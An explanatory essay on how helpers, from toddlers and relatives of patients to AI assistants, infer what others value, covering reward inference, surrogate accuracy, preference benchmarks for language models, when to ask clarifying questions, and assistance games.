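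In experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, cited in Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025), a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors about rewards but, encouragingly, a more accurate one led to smaller errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data instead of assuming it, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

The size of an error also depends on how we measure it. Skalse criticises work by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan that compares reward functions number by number. Suppose one woman gets a reward of 0.01 from going round and 0 from the direct path, and another gets the reverse. Their rewards are numerically very close, but they prefer opposite routes. If we multiply all of one woman's rewards by a thousand, the new numbers are far from the old ones, but her preferences stay the same. A better measure for a helper is how much the helpee would lose if the helper acted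 on the wrong reward function.

Speech can settle some questions much faster than watching. If the woman says she loves the view from the hill, the neighbour has a good reason to leave the brambles alone. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a remark is just another action, so their argument applies to it too. The evidence would fit equally well if she always said the opposite of what she meant. But if the neighbour assumes that people usually mean what they say, one sentence can tell him what months of watching her walk could not. That assumption is only roughly true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

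### When the helpee sees the world differently

The woman who thinks the direct path is blocked knows the path exists but is wrong about its condition. Another woman might see only a gap in the hedge and not recognise it as a path. If the neighbour cleared the brambles without telling her, she would still walk past, but a signpost might help her. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that to infer someone's values, an observer also has to work out which concepts that person is using.

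Suppose a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she thinks of all the buildings as obstacles, she will get her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked may then wrongly conclude that she likes the restaurant better.

Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blue blocks stood in the way, but some had notches, shown as lighter squares, that a person could walk through. In each of four scenarios, a simulated walker crossed three mazes. The walker preferred one of the goals and either used the notches or treated every block as solid.

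In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches. The walker went to the pink goal in the one maze where it could be reached without using a notch, and to the yellow goal in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow. A model that also inferred how the walker saw the maze correctly identified the preference for pink.

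When 100 people judged the same scenarios, 70% got the hardest one right, and 98% or 99% got each of the other three right. Their judgements of the walkers' preferences correlated at 0.97 with the model that included both concepts and rewards, and at 0.76 with the model that included only rewards. Because there were only four scenarios, these correlations are weak evidence about how people reason. Participants also read in the instructions that walkers might not notice the notches and would always go to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. A helper usually has to think of such explanations unprompted. Rane and colleagues also acknowledge that real settings have countless more features than their mazes.

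They also give an upper limit on the loss from ignoring a difference in concepts. This limit is proportional to the size of the difference, the largest possible reward and γ/(1 − γ)². The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so even a small misunderstanding could cause a large loss for someone who cares about the distant future.

A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about what options a person had. Skalse cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic for inferring rewards. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. Someone who took their not applying as a lack of interest would withhold help from people who want it.

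### Carrying values over to new settings

Even a complete record of the woman's walks would leave out many things she cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had a chance to run away from one, so nobody could have learned this from his behaviour towards scorpions. He calls this the value generalization problem. It gets worse as a helper becomes more capable, because the helper can bring about more situations in which nobody has seen the helpee choose.

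His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because most people value their health. Likewise, if Miriam gets a flu shot, she probably values being vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, being healthy is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. If she gets nothing else from the vaccine, its value to her is

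(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6

If she became immune in some other way, the value of being vaccinated would fall to 0. An observer who knew only that she likes being vaccinated would still offer her the shot, but one who understood why she wanted it would stop. That observer might also offer to keep her away from a friend with flu, even though no one has seen her choose that.

This is a useful answer to the scorpion problem, but to apply it a helper must know Miriam's beliefs and her more basic values, which are ambiguous in the same ways as the walker's. For example, her action does not show whether she fears being ill or missing work. If she fears missing work, she may not want the shot during a long holiday. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a helper should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs.

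### Settling only what the help depends on

The neighbour can decide what to do about the brambles without resolving all of this. Skalse and Abate judge whether two reward functions are close enough by what they will be used for. By that standard, he can ignore any difference that would not change how he helps, as he could with the box at the shared door. He then has less to infer, but he must still assume that the woman is not trying to make her own life worse.

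If her four possible reasons are equally likely and her habit would survive the clearing, cutting back the brambles would save her an average of (0 + 2 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.55 per walk. Before giving up his Saturday, he could tell her the direct path is passable. If she had thought it was blocked, she will start using it and save 1 per walk, and clearing it will save her 1 more. If she keeps going round, clearing it would save her less than 0.1 per walk on average, so he can probably keep his Saturday without finding out whether she likes the view, hardly minds the walk or has never thought about it.

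## How well people and AI systems judge what others value

The more is at stake, the more it matters how accurately a helper guesses what the other person values. Psychologists and doctors have tested such guesses by comparing them with what the other person said or chose. To interpret the scores, we need to know what counted as a correct guess and how often someone who knew nothing about the person would have guessed correctly.

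### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested 159 children aged 14 or 18 months. Each child tried crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both, looking delighted with one and disgusted by the other. She held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some. The right answer was the food she had enjoyed, which was crackers for about half the children and broccoli for the rest.

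| Age | Right when she liked the crackers | Right when she liked the broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% | 13% |
| 18 months | 76% | 69% |

The 14-month-olds who gave the experimenter food mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had liked. But 68% of the 14-month-olds gave her nothing, so the 13% who gave her broccoli when she liked it were one child out of eight. Of the 18-month-olds, 30% gave nothing, and the average for the rest combines two age groups that did very differently. When she liked broccoli, half of those younger than about 18.3 months gave her crackers, compared with 8% of the older ones.

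Some children may have known what she wanted but preferred to keep it. A few 18-month-olds held out a piece of food and then snatched it back, but only when she wanted the food they also liked.

*Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) also places the change between 14 and 18 months, and cites later studies in support. One of these, *The Child as Econometrician*, models the change as learning from evidence. A child who starts by assuming everyone has the same tastes has reason to give up that assumption after seeing people disagree.

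It is less clear what the children understood. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, point out that a child could pass by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas, without grasping that the woman saw the food differently. In their own study, however, young children could report a character's wicked desires as easily as neutral ones, which is hard to explain if children think only about what is good for whom. A child who thinks in terms of adults and children would still give the woman her broccoli, but would also give broccoli to an adult who prefers crackers.

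Children also have to learn that people's wishes change. *What will you want tomorrow?* found that children, unlike adults, mispredict what another person will want in the future.

### Who needs the help more

Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, tested whether children favour the person who has more to gain from their help. In one of six tasks, two women each wanted to play a xylophone, and a drumstick lying midway between them fell to the floor. Both reached for it with the same longing expression, but one had more drumsticks nearby. The child could give the fallen drumstick to either woman.

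Across the six tasks, children of about one and a half helped the needier woman 30 times and the other woman 40 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Children of about three and a half helped the needier woman 88 times and the other 62 times, a reliable preference. The younger children looked at both women in almost every trial, so they had not overlooked either one. But they helped in only about a quarter of trials, which leaves few choices to judge them by. The older children chose the needier woman 59% of the times they helped, a modest preference that fits with the finding that three-year-olds did not reliably choose the shorter trip for the kobo.

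At home, the person being helped can say whether the help worked. Hammond and Brownell (2018), in *Happily Unhelpful*, surveyed 528 American parents of children aged one to four and asked whether the child's help with chores was ever unhelpful, for example by mixing clean laundry with dirty. About 76% said yes, including 77% for one-year-olds and 75% for four-year-olds, although parents rated older children as more inclined to help and comfort others.

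Children's help may still improve with age. The question was whether a child was ever unhelpful, so a four-year-old who spoils one chore in fifty counts the same as a toddler who spoils them all. Four-year-olds also took part in about twice as many kinds of chore, which gave them more chances to go wrong. Some parents enjoyed the help even when it slowed them down. One mother wrote of her daughter's inaccurate recipes, "Cooking makes her happy so it makes me happy as well." The girl was a hindrance if help is measured by steps saved, but her mother valued her happiness as well as getting dinner ready.

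### Relatives predicting for patients

When a patient can no longer communicate, doctors often ask a relative to act as a surrogate and decide on the patient's behalf. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that in many cases no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

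To test surrogates, researchers ask patients which treatments they would accept in imagined situations, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

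Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a median agreement of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75%. In a 1997 study it includes, 60 surrogates averaged 63%, but their accuracy ranged from 17% in one situation to 97% in another. A surrogate's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well they will judge the particular decision a family faces.

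The way researchers ask also affects the result. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates did better when the situation was extreme, when they had to give a definite answer, and when they were explicitly told to answer as the patient would. The paper also describes a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of care, and 60% of surrogates said they were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing treatment to stay alive. If those surrogates had been made to guess, some would have guessed right, so the 35% is not directly comparable to the 68%.

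The evidence conflicts on whether surrogates judge better when they have already discussed the patient's preferences. In the pooled studies, earlier discussion made no significant difference. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, also in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a member of the research team. Perhaps many families who say they have discussed the patient's preferences have only exchanged remarks such as "I wouldn't want to be a burden," which do not settle whether the patient would accept a feeding tube for two weeks.

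*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That does not fit the 68% figure if chance means a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. But a surrogate can do better than a coin toss without knowing anything specific to the patient.

### Using oneself as a guide

The easiest way to predict someone's choice is to ask what you would choose, which psychologists call projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they themselves would.

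Projection is right exactly as often as two people agree. Suppose a share q of people would accept a certain treatment and the rest would refuse it. If someone projects onto a stranger, the chance of being right is

q² + (1 − q)²

The first term is the chance that both would accept, and the second is the chance that both would refuse.

| Share who would accept | Right by projecting | Right by always predicting "accept" |
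|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

If 80% of people held the same view, strangers who simply assumed that others shared their own view would be right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates in the pooled studies. The match is a coincidence, since the studies covered many treatments on which opinion was divided in different ways. But a score of 68% is not, by itself, evidence that a husband knows anything about his wife that a stranger does not.

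The last column is never lower than the middle one, so anyone who knows what most people want should predict that instead of projecting. Someone who doesn't know can still learn from his own preference, because he is one member of the population. If he starts out thinking every value of q is equally likely, he should put the chance that the next person would accept the treatment at 1/2. Finding that he would accept it himself raises that chance to 2/3. He would be wrong to give his own preference more weight than anyone else's. If he then hears that two strangers would refuse, the chance should fall to 2/5, even though his own preference hasn't changed.

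This also explains why the 14-month-olds' method is better than it looks. Nearly all the children liked crackers, so a child who offered crackers to another child would usually have been right. The method failed because the experimenter had unusual tastes and had just displayed them. Projecting may also work well for couples, to the extent that people choose partners who resemble them or grow more alike over the years. It fails where partners differ, which is where a helper most needs to know the other person.

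Surrogates sometimes project their own wishes knowingly. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Surrogates who understand what their partner wants may also answer wrongly because the two differ in how willing they are to take risks. A wife may know that her husband would like to live if he could recover, and still accept a risk for him that he would have declined.

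Trying harder to imagine another person's point of view may not help people judge that person more accurately. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They compared the accuracy of participants told to put themselves in another person's place with that of participants given no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting which activities a spouse would like. Most people expected the instruction to help, but it did not consistently do so, and if it had any overall effect, it made people slightly less accurate. It led them to rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no better as evidence. In some of the experiments, it also made them more confident.

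In the final experiment, people predicted another person's answers more accurately when they could discuss the questions with that person beforehand, but not when they only imagined that person's perspective. A husband who tries to imagine his wife's wishes can draw only on what he already believes about her. If he wrongly believes that she would hate to depend on a machine, imagining her perspective will not correct him.

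### Predicting patients' choices by computer

If most people's preferences are a better guide to a patient's choice than one's own, a computer might predict that choice from surveys. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler put forward an early version of this idea in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the fuller proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler made in 2014 for a "patient preference predictor." Researchers would ask many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose. Rid and Wendler argued that the predictor could be at least as accurate as a surrogate for an average person.

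The arithmetic of projection makes this plausible, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports critics' objection that decisions about a patient should rest on that patient's own values, not on what people of the same age, race or income tend to want. In one response, Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, which would be a language model (a program trained to produce text) further trained on the patient's own writing, such as social media posts.

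Nobody has yet shown that these predictors do better than a relative. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review from November 2024, found that programs that predict what people will buy or watch had not been extended to patients' medical decisions. In June 2026, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* said research still had to settle how the predictors compare with surrogates, though it suggested that AI might prove more reliable overall.

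A predictor also needs accurate data about what patients want, and hospital records may not supply it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records agreed with the wishes they had expressed in only 30.2% of cases. The records are probably worse for some groups than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that they often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of different wishes and partly because of mistrust of hospitals. A model that took a missing order as a wish for resuscitation would fail to distinguish patients who want resuscitation from those who have no order because they mistrust hospitals.

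*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their preferences in ways that are hard to predict, so even a perfect record of past wishes can go out of date. This limits how accurately either relatives or computers can predict what a patient wants. Most tests of surrogates don't measure this problem because they compare the prediction with what the patient says at about the same time.

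Patients may also care about who decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to make the decisions if they no longer could. If a patient feels strongly about this, someone who hands the decision to a more accurate program could be misjudging her values, even if the program picks the treatment she would have picked.

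### Language models and their users

Language models face a more everyday version of the same task when a user who has mentioned a bad knee and a dislike of crowds later asks for a holiday plan. The user should not have to repeat these details. Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* with 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. Users stated some preferences outright and only implied others, and an answer was correct if it respected the preference. After ten turns of conversation, most of the models got fewer than 10% right unless they had a reminder or other assistance. They did badly even with preferences they had been told, so much of the problem is a failure to use information rather than to infer it.

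*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, gave models the record of up to 60 past sessions with a simulated user whose tastes and circumstances changed over time. The models then had to pick, from four replies, the one that best suited the user's current tastes and circumstances. The leading models at the time chose correctly in about half of the cases, compared with 25% for guessing. A follow-up later that year, *PersonaMem-v2*, used records in which most preferences were only implied, and leading models scored between 37% and 48%.

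Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can now do. They are also hard to compare with the 68% for relatives, because the questions had more than two possible answers and the users were invented, so they had no relatives who could take the same test. The correct answers came from profiles the designers had written for each user. A high score would show that a model could recover a consistent set of tastes from a conversation, but real people are less consistent and have no profile that lists what they want.

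*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) avoids part of this problem by stating a patient's values and testing whether medical advice changes in response. It gave four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) descriptions of medical cases, with either no stated preferences or one of twelve statements, such as that the patient values quality of life more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5, and reported whether the patient's values had influenced the recommendation.

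Comparing the ratings with and without a statement is a good check on those reports. If a model reports that the patient's wish for fewer side effects influenced its advice, but it recommends the same treatment at the same rating either way, there is little reason to believe the report. The comparison cannot show how much the advice should have changed, though, because a patient who would give up a month of life for fewer side effects could make the same statement as one who would give up five years.

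### What a wrong guess costs

An accuracy score counts every error equally, but a helper should care more about some errors than others. Studies of gifts instead measure how much value is lost. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students what their gifts had probably cost and what the gifts were worth to them in money, leaving sentiment aside. He estimated that between a tenth and a third of the value was lost. Gifts from grandparents, aunts and uncles lost more than gifts from friends and partners, as expected if the loss comes from not knowing the recipient's tastes.

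Other economists disputed the result. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway ran a similar survey in 1996 and found that people valued their gifts at more than the estimated price on average. John List and Jason Shogren also found a gain in 1998, when they asked people to name prices at which they would actually sell their gifts. Selling prices may exaggerate the value, because people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Waldfogel avoided some of these difficulties in 2005 by asking people to value both their gifts and things they had bought for themselves. Their own purchases gave them 10% to 18% more value per dollar spent than gifts did. That seems the fairest estimate of the value lost through givers' ignorance, although it leaves out the pleasure of being given something.

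Misjudging what treatment a patient wants can lead to too much treatment or too little, and either can do far more harm than an unwanted jumper, which usually wastes no more than its price. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated some outcomes, such as needing a breathing tube to live, as bad as death or worse. For these patients, unwanted treatment could be more harmful than going without treatment they would have accepted.

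Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would accept a treatment and 30 would refuse it. One surrogate program predicts that everyone would accept. Another correctly predicts refusal for 25 of the 30 who would refuse, but also wrongly predicts it for 35 of the 70 who would accept. In the table, going without a wanted treatment counts as a harm of 10, on a scale that we assume is the same for all patients.

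| | Predicts that everyone accepts | Quicker to predict refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70 | 60 |
| Patients given treatment they would refuse | 30 | 5 |
| Patients denied treatment they would accept | 0 | 35 |
| Total loss if unwanted treatment costs 10 | 300 | 400 |
| Total loss if unwanted treatment costs 40 | 1,200 | 550 |

If both errors are equally bad, the more accurate program does less harm. If unwanted treatment is four times as bad as the other error, the less accurate program does less than half as much harm as the more accurate one. The two programs do equal harm when the harm of unwanted treatment is set at 14.

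A relative deciding for one patient faces the same problem. If the chance that she would accept treatment is p, her expected loss is 40(1 − p) if she is treated and 10p if she is not, so the relative should agree to treatment only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.7, refusing has the lower expected loss, even though she would probably have accepted. If the two losses were swapped, the relative should agree whenever p is above 0.2.

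## Asking, requesting and showing

A relative deciding for a patient who can no longer answer has to guess, but the neighbour with the box can ask. A question takes some of the helpee's time and attention, so the neighbour should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth it.

### The price of a question

Suppose asking takes the woman one minute and the neighbour always learns where the box is going. He then carries it to the right room and saves her 6 − 1 = 5 minutes, while opening the door would save her 2. Carrying the box to the attic without asking saves her 12p − 6 minutes on average, which is less than 5 if p is below 11/12. The same calculation applies to the kitchen, so he should ask unless he is more than about 92% sure of one room.

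When the alternative to asking is acting on the best guess, the rule is:

ask when (chance of guessing wrong) × (what a wrong guess loses) > price of the question

Here a wrong guess loses her 12 minutes, because he wastes 6 minutes of her time instead of saving 6. If a wrong delivery wasted an hour, the loss would be 66 minutes, and he should ask unless he was more than 98% sure. But if the question took her more than 4 minutes, he should never ask, because opening the door would be better.

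At p = 0.9, asking saves her only 0.2 minutes more than carrying the box to the attic without asking. He can do better by announcing that he is taking it there and letting her object. If objecting takes her a minute, she spends that minute only one time in ten, so she saves 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 minutes on average. This works only if she hears him and is willing to speak up.

Waiting can also be less of a burden than asking. If the woman walks purposefully (β = 1), two steps in the same direction make him 98% sure of the room, and she takes two such steps 79% of the time. If he carries the box when she does and asks otherwise, he saves her about 5.6 minutes on average, minus any time lost by waiting.

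The woman can make a request so that he doesn't have to ask. She knows where the box is going, so she could tell if his guess was wrong. But she doesn't know what he is guessing, and she may say nothing because she thinks the destination is obvious.

### Unreliable and vague answers

People misspeak and mishear, so suppose the woman's answer identifies the right room only 80% of the time. At p = 0.5, the answer saves 1.6 minutes on average, the same as the equally reliable remark he overheard, so asking is worth a minute of her time. At p = 0.8, he does better not to ask. If she says the attic, p rises to 0.94, and carrying the box there saves 5.3 minutes on average. If she says the kitchen, p falls to 0.5, and his best choice is to open the door, which saves 2 minutes. She will say the attic 68% of the time, so he saves her 0.68 × 5.3 + 0.32 × 2 = 4.2 minutes on average, or 3.2 after subtracting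 the minute the question takes. That is less than the 3.6 minutes he saves on average by taking the box to the attic without asking.

An answer can also be true but vague. Suppose the box could be for any of four rooms, two of them upstairs, and she answers "upstairs". Choosing one of the two at random would save her nothing on average, but carrying the box to the landing might save her 4 minutes whichever room it is for. That is 2 minutes more than opening the door would save her, in exchange for the 1 minute lost by asking. Asking which room would save her another 2 minutes, but if a second question irritated her as much as losing 3 minutes, he should leave the box on the landing.

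He also has to choose what to ask about. In the earlier case, where p was 0.9 and she might hate handing over the box, knowing whether she minded was worth 1.4 minutes and knowing the destination was worth 1. If each question takes a minute, "Shall I take that?" is worth asking, but "Where is it going?" gains nothing on balance. If she says she doesn't mind, knowing the destination is then worth 1.2 minutes, so the second question becomes slightly worthwhile.

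### When the helpee does not know yet

Sometimes the helpee doesn't know what they want either. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out that most methods of learning preferences assume people choose more or less in line with what they want. Such methods can fail when people are still finding out what that is. Chan and colleagues study a robot that helps someone with a bandit task, which involves repeatedly choosing among options, such as slot machines, whose average payoffs are unknown.

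Suppose a guest will drink ten cups of tea during her stay. Her host has two kinds, and she has tasted neither. Each cup of one kind would be worth 10 to her and each cup of the other 4, but nobody knows which is which. If the host asks her to choose and serves only that kind, she gets a total of 70 on average. If he first gives her a sip of each, which reduces the total by 1, she gets 99. He would also be wrong to take a choice she made before tasting as evidence of her taste, although her choices after trying both would be good evidence.

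Instructions given in advance have a similar weakness. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) note in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that designers often collect scores or demonstrations before training a machine, when people are least certain what information it will need. Scores carry little information, while demonstrations take a lot of effort and may carry more information than the machine needs.

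### The assistance game

The woman can also choose her actions for what they will tell the neighbour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into a model they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human (the helpee) and a robot (the helper), and these rules:

- The helpee knows the reward function, represented by θ, and the helper does not.
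- Both know how likely each θ was at the start, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions.
- On each turn, both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ.
- Both try to maximize the expected total reward, and they may give later rewards less weight.

A helper can share a person's reward without sharing her tastes. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, not want coffee for itself. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model treats the behaviour of the person being helped as a fixed part of the environment. In an assistance game, that person is a player whose reward depends on what the helper does next, so she has a reason to teach it.

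In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the helpee and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The helper initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The helpee makes two items, then the helper makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the helpee very slightly prefers staples, and the helper assumes she makes whatever has the most immediate value to her.

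| She makes | Worth to her | Helper's estimate of θ | Helper makes | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

Making two staples is efficient, but it makes her preference look much stronger than it is. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the helper's work is worth 4.1 more to her. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while an even mix is worth 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

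Being informative can also save time when there are only two possible goals. Suppose the neighbour thinks the attic and the kitchen equally likely and plans only to open the door. The shortest way to either room is down the middle of the hall, but the woman can veer towards the attic stairs early, which adds half a minute. If he takes the hint and carries the box up, she saves 5.5 minutes, which is more than if he had asked. If he misses it and opens the door, she saves 1.5 minutes instead of 2. Veering saves more time on average if the chance that he will take the hint is greater than one in eight.

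Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared efficient and informative demonstrations in a simulation. A robot watched a demonstrator move around a grid, inferred which areas were valuable, and then moved around by itself. In their illustration, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the informative demonstrator visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after informative demonstrations. A computer produced both kinds of demonstration, so the result does not show that people teach this way.

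### Learning while helping

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan that people once considered for making AI safe. Researchers would infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize them. The post presents assistance games as a response to some of the plan's problems.

Under such a plan, the helper finishes learning before it starts to help. In an assistance game it does both together, so it can decide what to learn as it goes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2020 paper by Shah and others with showing that such a helper can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward-learning methods.

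If the neighbour is helping with ten boxes, learning as he helps saves the woman time. If he has to learn everything first, he asks about all ten, which takes her ten minutes. If he can learn as he helps, he opens the shared door straight away, sees which way she turns with each box, and asks only about the three she leaves in the hall, which takes her three minutes. He also avoids asking about boxes that she turns out to want to carry herself.

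The helper can also learn from the house. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If the attic is full of winter clothes, a box of coats probably belongs there. This evidence is especially useful for learning what to leave alone, which people often forget to mention. But a helper who used nothing else would want to keep everything as it was, so Shah treats the evidence as a starting point for learning from the person.

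### Clarifying questions from AI assistants

An AI assistant faces the neighbour's choice whenever a request could mean two things. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long document without saying whether it is for a colleague or a customer. If the assistant guesses wrong, she loses 2 minutes reading and rejecting the summary. Answering a question takes her half a minute. By the earlier rule, the assistant should ask if it is less than 75% sure of its guess. If it is about to send the summary out itself and a mistake would take 20 minutes to put right, it should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure. When a mistake would waste little time, a quick draft may be better than a question, especially for a user who can't say what she wants until she sees it.

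Training can discourage assistants from asking clarifying questions. Developers often train assistants on people's approval of individual replies, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that this kind of feedback tends to neglect the later effects of each decision. A clarifying question is valuable only for its later effects, so someone who rates one reply at a time may prefer a confident guess.

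*AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly criticizes assistants that autocomplete a user's work for predicting or replacing the user's actions instead of complementing them. It presents assistance games as another way to train assistants. In these games, the assistant's reward depends on the user's actual goal, which *AssistanceZero* argues removes incentives to deceive.

Asking is also pointless if the assistant doesn't use the answer, and the models that Zhao and colleagues tested often failed to use preferences that users had already stated. A user whose answers are ignored has good reason to resent further questions.

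### Teaching and reading actions as teaching

The woman who veers towards the stairs gains only if the neighbour understands why. She has to think about what he will infer, he has to think about what she expects him to infer, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this regress by letting the two players agree on their strategies before the game, but acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow one.

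Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, instead look for two strategies that fit each other. The "pedagogic" helpee considers how her actions will change the helper's beliefs and therefore its actions. The "pragmatic" helper interprets her actions assuming she does this. Her choices follow the softmax, but the value of each action is now the best total the team can expect after it. That total depends on how the helper interprets the action, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses, so the method works out both together.

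In one example, a cook wants to make soup, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the cook does nothing. A literal robot assumes she acts without considering what it might learn from her, so it still thinks she probably wants salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup.

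Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often a team would succeed with four possible recipes. The cook took into account what the pragmatic robot would infer, but not what the literal robot would.

| How reliably the cook chooses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the cooks are simulated and behave exactly as the robot expects. They also can't or won't name the recipe, though that would usually be easier than giving a hint.

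More than one pair of strategies may also fit together. If the helpee can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, matching the colours is the obvious convention, but the opposite works equally well if both helper and helpee follow it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, and suggest that robots will need to do so too.

### One round of reasoning

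Solving the whole game is usually too slow for a robot that must respond at once. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026 by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, identifies games in which a short calculation is enough. In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and the helpee and the robot will each add one. The shape they are building needs either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top.

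Suppose the helpee wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that goal only a 20% chance. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted this shape would always do that, while someone who wanted one block at the side and one on top would do it half the time. The probability of her real goal rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so the robot puts its block on top and makes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, and the result is the same. She cannot get the shape she wants whenever the robot starts with less than a one in three chance for her real goal.

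Reasoning one round further fixes this. A helpee who expects a slightly unreliable literal robot will choose differently for each goal. The next table shows her expected score if each correctly placed block earns 1 point, each wrongly placed block loses 1 point, and the robot chooses by the softmax with β = 1.

| Goal | She places at the side | She places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
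| One at the side, one on top | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Placing the block on top is better for the second goal because it leaves the literal robot certain of the goal. A pragmatic robot can therefore take a block on top to mean the second goal and a block at the side to mean the first. It then completes the right shape for either goal, whatever it believed at the start.

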